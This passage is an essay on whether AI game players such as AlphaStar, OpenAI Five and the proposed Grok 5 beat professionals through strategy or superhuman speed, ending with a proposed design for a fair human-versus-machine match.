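- Three main versions, one for each race, were the ones that would eventually play people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and most of the rest on past members of the league, with some games reserved for past exploiters and for old versions they could no longer beat.
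- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main versions. When one could beat all three main versions in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind added a frozen copy of it to the league. The exploiter then went back to being a plain imitator of human play and started again, which encouraged it to find a different weakness.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

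The main versions also faced difficult opponents more often. If a main version beat an opponent with probability x, its chance of facing that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p set to 2, an opponent it beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25 and one it beats 90% of the time gets 0.01, so it would play the harder opponent 25 times as often.

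This changes the calculation in the earlier example. If an exploiter finds the rare plan and the league raises its share from one game in 1,000 to one in ten, the defence adds eight points to the overall win rate and takes away only 0.9, so training now favours learning the defence.

In DeepMind's tests, main versions that trained without exploiters had a rating of 1,540 against the test opponents. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By DeepMind's formula, a player rated 1,824 would beat one rated 1,540 about two-thirds of the time.

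The exploiters could find only weaknesses that a program starting from human-like play could learn to use in the time available. Some of the test opponents were themselves early exploiters from the full league, so the test may also have favoured versions that had trained against exploiters. A better check would have been to let professionals play the final version repeatedly and look for weaknesses the exploiters had missed.

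### Humans lose to surprises too

Human players also lose to tactics they haven't seen, so professionals normally study an opponent's past games. Kasparov complained that he hadn't been able to study Deep Blue's games before their match, and MaNa had the same disadvantage against AlphaStar in December 2018. It would therefore be unfair to count every loss to a surprise as a failure of strategy. AlphaStar's one defeat is no more proof of poor strategy than MaNa's five defeats are.

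This defence is convincing for a first loss but weak for a tenth. A human team that lost to split-pushing would talk about it afterwards and try something else. OpenAI Five couldn't adapt between matches because OpenAI had switched off its learning for the public event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Every team faced the same system, however often split-pushing had already beaten it.

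Letting OpenAI Five keep learning during the public games would probably have made little difference. GamesBeat reports that those games totalled 10.7 years of play, about as much as OpenAI Five produced in 12 minutes of training, so ten defeats would have been a tiny part of what it learned from. People can change their plan after one or two games, and Irpan suspected that learning from so few examples is one of the last abilities humans can still take pride in.

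OpenAI could presumably have fixed the weakness by adding split-pushing opponents to the training. Brockman had said before the 2018 matches that his team usually overtook opponents within a week or two of reaching their level. Such a fix would have made the system a better Dota player, but it wouldn't have shown that the system could adapt to an opponent by itself, because the engineers would have noticed the problem and the system would have learned the answer in training.

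### What repeated defeats imply

One StarCraft fan observed in 2019 that a program could be first on the ladder even if anyone could learn a specific way to beat it. This is possible because a win rate depends on what opponents usually do. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate shows that its play worked against nearly everything that thousands of teams tried, but the ten-game streak against it shows that it had no answer to at least one good plan and couldn't find one when it needed to.

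Strategic skill includes both choosing plans and adapting them, and the machines were much better at choosing them. Their plans beat almost everyone who faced them for the first time. But when MaNa and the ten-game team found something that worked against the machines, they could keep doing it.

These defeats also give some support to the view that OpenAI Five relied heavily on its precision in fights, since one way to beat it was to avoid them. A human team that relied on fighting would have trouble with the same plan, but a world-champion team would be unlikely to lose ten games in a row to it.

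## What a match that settled the question would need

Critics attributed the machines' wins to bursts of commands, perfect aim, quick reactions, extra information, surprise or luck. A better match would remove each of these or measure how much it mattered. Such a match would be easiest to design for StarCraft, because it has the best measurements of how fast people play.

### Commands, aim and delay

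The cap on commands has to apply over short periods, because AlphaStar's first cap let it save up commands for battle. Fast professionals usually peak at 17 to 29 commands in five seconds of combat. A cap of 17 per five seconds would allow for some error in the estimate of human speed. A second cap of perhaps five in any one second would stop the machine from issuing all 17 at once.

These caps should count only effective actions, so that they don't have to be raised to allow for pointless clicks, as Pietikäinen suspected DeepMind had done. Camera movements need a separate cap because Korzekwa's figures for the professionals exclude them.

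The machine's accuracy needs a separate limit, and a fixed rate of random misclicks would be too crude because people aim worse when they hurry. Fitts's law, a standard result in psychology, gives the time to reach a target as about a + b × log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that depend on the person and the device. If both constants are 0.1 seconds, a player takes 0.3 seconds to reach a unit 50 pixels wide and 100 pixels away, and 0.6 seconds if the same unit is 800 pixels away. Researchers could record professionals' mouse movements, work out their constants and how often they miss, and make the machine's pointer behave the same way. The machine could then no longer pick damaged Stalkers out of a crowd faster or more reliably than a person.

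The reaction delay should be a minimum for every response, because an average lets the system react faster in battle. The minimum should also cover the time a player needs to recognise a threat and choose a response, which the usual human figure leaves out. OpenAI Five's average of 217 milliseconds was close to that figure, but Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) quotes OG's captain, N0tail, as complaining after the match about a machine "being able to out-reflex you over and over". Researchers should therefore time professionals in the game itself, for example from the moment an enemy hero appears to the moment they cast a spell at it.

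All these limits should apply throughout training, as AlphaStar's caps on its actions did.

### The same screen

The machine should work from the picture on the screen, as Motherboard proposed for OpenAI Five. It would still have an advantage, because a program can measure every health bar to the pixel and examine the whole screen at once, while people see sharply only near the point they are looking at. Blurring all but a small part of the picture would force the machine to choose where to look, as its opponent must.

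In team games, each hero should also have its own copy of the program, and the copies should communicate only by voice or typed messages. This would address the complaint that OpenAI Five's heroes had telepathy.

### How many games

A ten-game match would usually fail to distinguish a machine that is exactly as good as its opponents, and wins 50% of its games, from a better one that wins 60%. If the test for being better were winning at least eight games, the equal machine would pass about 5% of the time, and the better machine would pass only 17% of the time.

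With 160 games, an equal player wins 80 on average. The standard deviation is √(160 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 6.3 games, so the chance of 91 or more wins is again about 5%. The better machine wins 96 on average and reaches 91 about 81% of the time. It therefore takes about 160 games to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. Eight professionals could play 20 games each, for a total of about 27 hours of StarCraft.

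The professionals should all face the same version, receive the replays and be free to practise against it. The order of the wins then matters as well as the total. If the machine wins 60 of the first 80 games and 36 of the last 80, it has won 60% overall, but the humans have worked out how to beat it.

Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo shows how long this can take. Lee lost the first three games, and by the third felt there was no way to win. In the fourth, according to his account in OhmyNews' *이세돌·페이커가 말하는 AI 시대 인간의 가치*, he tried to provoke an error with a move that would have been a petty trick against a person. He won that game, which a three-game match would not have included, then went back to normal play for the fifth and lost.

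The machine should be allowed to learn between games, since its opponents can. But its engineers shouldn't change it during the match, because a successful adjustment might then be their work rather than the machine's.

### The same match at several speeds

A win under a cap of 17 commands would answer the critics, but a loss could be due to the cap. To resolve this, equally trained versions of the AI would need to play people at several cap settings, a comparison that DeepMind never published. The table shows two made-up sets of results.

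| Commands allowed in five seconds | Win rate if speed matters little | Win rate if speed decides |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 30% |
| 29 | 61% | 48% |
| 50 | 62% | 75% |

If the machine wins at every limit on its command rate, its edge must come from something other than speed. If it needs more commands than fast professionals usually manage in combat just to break even, speed is making up for weaker decisions. Researchers could vary the delay and the aiming error in the same way.

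Go players already use handicaps like this to measure a gap in strength. *알파고 이긴 이세돌 “인류대표 페이커, 일론 머스크 AI 이긴다” 호언장담* (박, 2026) reports that Lee kept playing AI programs privately until 2021 and could beat them with a two-move handicap but never on even terms. A StarCraft researcher could similarly report the number of commands at which the machine and the professionals are evenly matched.

This part of the design takes many games, because luck affects the results at both of the settings being compared. With the same risks of error as before, distinguishing a 60% win rate at one setting from 50% at another takes about 300 games at each. Distinguishing 75% from 50% takes only about 45 at each, so it makes sense to start with settings that are far apart.

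Meeting all these requirements still wouldn't make the match completely fair in the sense that Canaan and colleagues consider impossible. But the match would only need to show which side made better decisions.

### The Grok 5 challenge

Musk issued his League of Legends challenge on 25 November 2025 and wanted the match played in 2026. T1 replied "We are ready. Are you?" with an animated picture of Faker. Gogoi reports in *Elon Musk Challenges Pro League of Legends Team To Battle Grok AI* that Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the game's publisher, Riot Games, answered "let's discuss".

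Other players mostly expected T1 to win, if the match happened at all. The former professional Joedat "Voyboy" Esfahani thought it definitely wasn't possible by 2026, and Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok, as Sheep Esports reported. That December, Faker said he was looking forward to the match and believed T1 would win, according to Financial News' *'Faker' Lee Sang-hyeok* (2025).

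In April 2026, Faker and Lee Sedol discussed the challenge on Korean television. Lee warned that humans have a delay between deciding and acting, and doubted that even Faker could win unless the AI was restricted. But he also thought Faker had a chance, because video games are very different from Go. Faker's condition was that reaction speeds be equal, which left both movement and judgement to decide the match. It is reasonable to treat both as part of skill at League of Legends, but a side could still win such a match through better control rather than better plans.

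Here is how Musk's published terms compare with the design above.

| Feature | Musk's terms |
|---|---|
| Commands over short periods | Click rate "no faster than human", with no period given |
| Reaction delay | No faster than human |
| Aiming error | Nothing |
| View | A camera pointed at the monitor, with 20/20 vision |
| Communication between the five heroes | Nothing |
| Number of games and chance to prepare | Nothing |
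| Several settings | Nothing |

Having the AI watch the monitor through a camera is the strongest part of the proposal. But a camera sees the whole monitor equally well, while a person has 20/20 vision only at the centre of their gaze.

The speed limits are vague enough that Sheep Esports took them to mean average human ability, while International Business Times took them to mean a professional's. That difference could decide a fight. The limit on click rate also has the same flaw as AlphaStar's first cap. League players click constantly to adjust their hero's path, so a machine allowed as many clicks as a professional could use more of them effectively.

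A single series would be weak evidence either way. Important League matches are usually best of five, and a team that wins 60% of its games against an opponent wins 68% of such series, compared with 50% for an equal team.

Musk also wants Grok 5 to learn the game by reading about it and experimenting, without League-specific training. A win would then be stronger evidence of general ability, but how Grok learned has little to do with whether its decisions in the match were better than T1's.

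*TLoL* (miscellaneousstuff, 2025), by a developer of AI tools for League, approved of the limit on speed because dodging all damage by calculation would be a "hydraulic press" way of winning. The developer thought that a program that could play League was entirely feasible, since AI had already beaten professionals at similar games, but that beating the champions would be much harder. Riot encrypts the game and runs strict anti-cheating software, which makes large-scale training difficult for outsiders. The developer's own attempt at a human-level League program had ended early. A serious attempt with Grok would be far easier if Riot provided an offline version or a way for programs to connect, as the makers of Dota 2 and StarCraft II had done.

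The match doesn't appear to have taken place, and nobody has announced a date. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reported on 7 December that it still hadn't come out. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) quotes Musk's prediction on 10 November that Grok 5 should overtake one of Anthropic's models within "2 or 3 months", which means January or February 2027. Musk will therefore almost certainly miss the deadline in the original challenge.

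### A forecast from 2016

Researchers had expected a match like this for years. In a 2016 survey by AI Impacts, the median machine-learning researcher gave even odds that by 2021 an AI that saw only a video of the screen would beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time.

AlphaStar came close two years early, but it received a list of units instead of video, and Churchill judged it to be below world-champion level. No public match had met the forecast's terms by the end of 2021. Gogoi reports that when Musk issued the League challenge in late 2025, Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's leaders, suggested that Grok 5 play StarCraft, with a mouse and keyboard as a bonus challenge. Vinyals evidently thought this was still worth trying.

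The missed date doesn't show that the task was too hard. The capture-the-flag programs described earlier had already learned a real-time game from screen pixels. OpenAI retired its Dota system in 2019, and Berner and colleagues had avoided images partly because of the computing power they would have required. The researchers may have been wrong mainly about how long companies would keep paying for this kind of work.

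Meeting the forecast would not have settled the argument about speed, because its terms limited what the machine could see but not how fast it could act.

### When the machine is the slow one

General models such as Grok and Claude have brought the opposite problem. In November 2025, Surya Dantuluri asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to play League of Legends. The model had no special training for the game, but it clicked and typed fairly effectively and adjusted its play. It didn't win, because it had to generate text before each action. miscellaneousstuff also noticed that it gave imprecise movement orders and had trouble telling objects apart. Models have improved a great deal since, so this attempt is a poor guide to how Grok 5 would do.

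*Lmgame Bench*, a set of tests that includes the real-time game Super Mario Bros, found similar weaknesses. Its slides list slow responses, especially from models that reason at length before answering, poor understanding of images, and mistakes that the models kept repeating. A match could avoid the problem of slow responses by using a game that mostly waits for the player, such as Pokémon, which both Claude and Google's Gemini have played from images, or by pausing the game while the model thinks.

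Pausing the game whenever a model needs time can help separate the quality of its decisions from its speed. If the model still loses, slowness can't be the reason. It must have misread the screen, chosen badly or failed to carry out its choices. If it wins only with the pauses, its decisions may be good, but it can't yet make them fast enough for a normal game.

However, pausing the game can give a slow machine superhuman reactions. If the game freezes for the five seconds a model needs to choose each action, a soldier with 10 points of health left in the battle between Red and Blue will still have 10 when the order to retreat arrives, because no game time has passed. To prevent this, the tester should let the game run for a human reaction time after the model receives each picture, before its order takes effect. The tester should also set the caps on commands in game time, not real time.

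Pauses are awkward with a human opponent. A 20-minute game with two decisions a second has 2,400 decisions, so pausing five seconds for each would add three hours and 20 minutes. The human could use that time to study the battle and plan the next move, and hiding the screen would prevent only the studying. Testing paused models against other programs would be simpler, but it would have the same weakness as DeepMind's experiment with different caps, which never showed how people would have done.

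A slow model that won without pauses would be much stronger evidence of strategic skill. If it could act only once every two seconds and still beat StarCraft professionals, with the same view of the game and no better aim than they have, its speed would have been a handicap throughout, and nobody would need to work out exactly how fast humans are.
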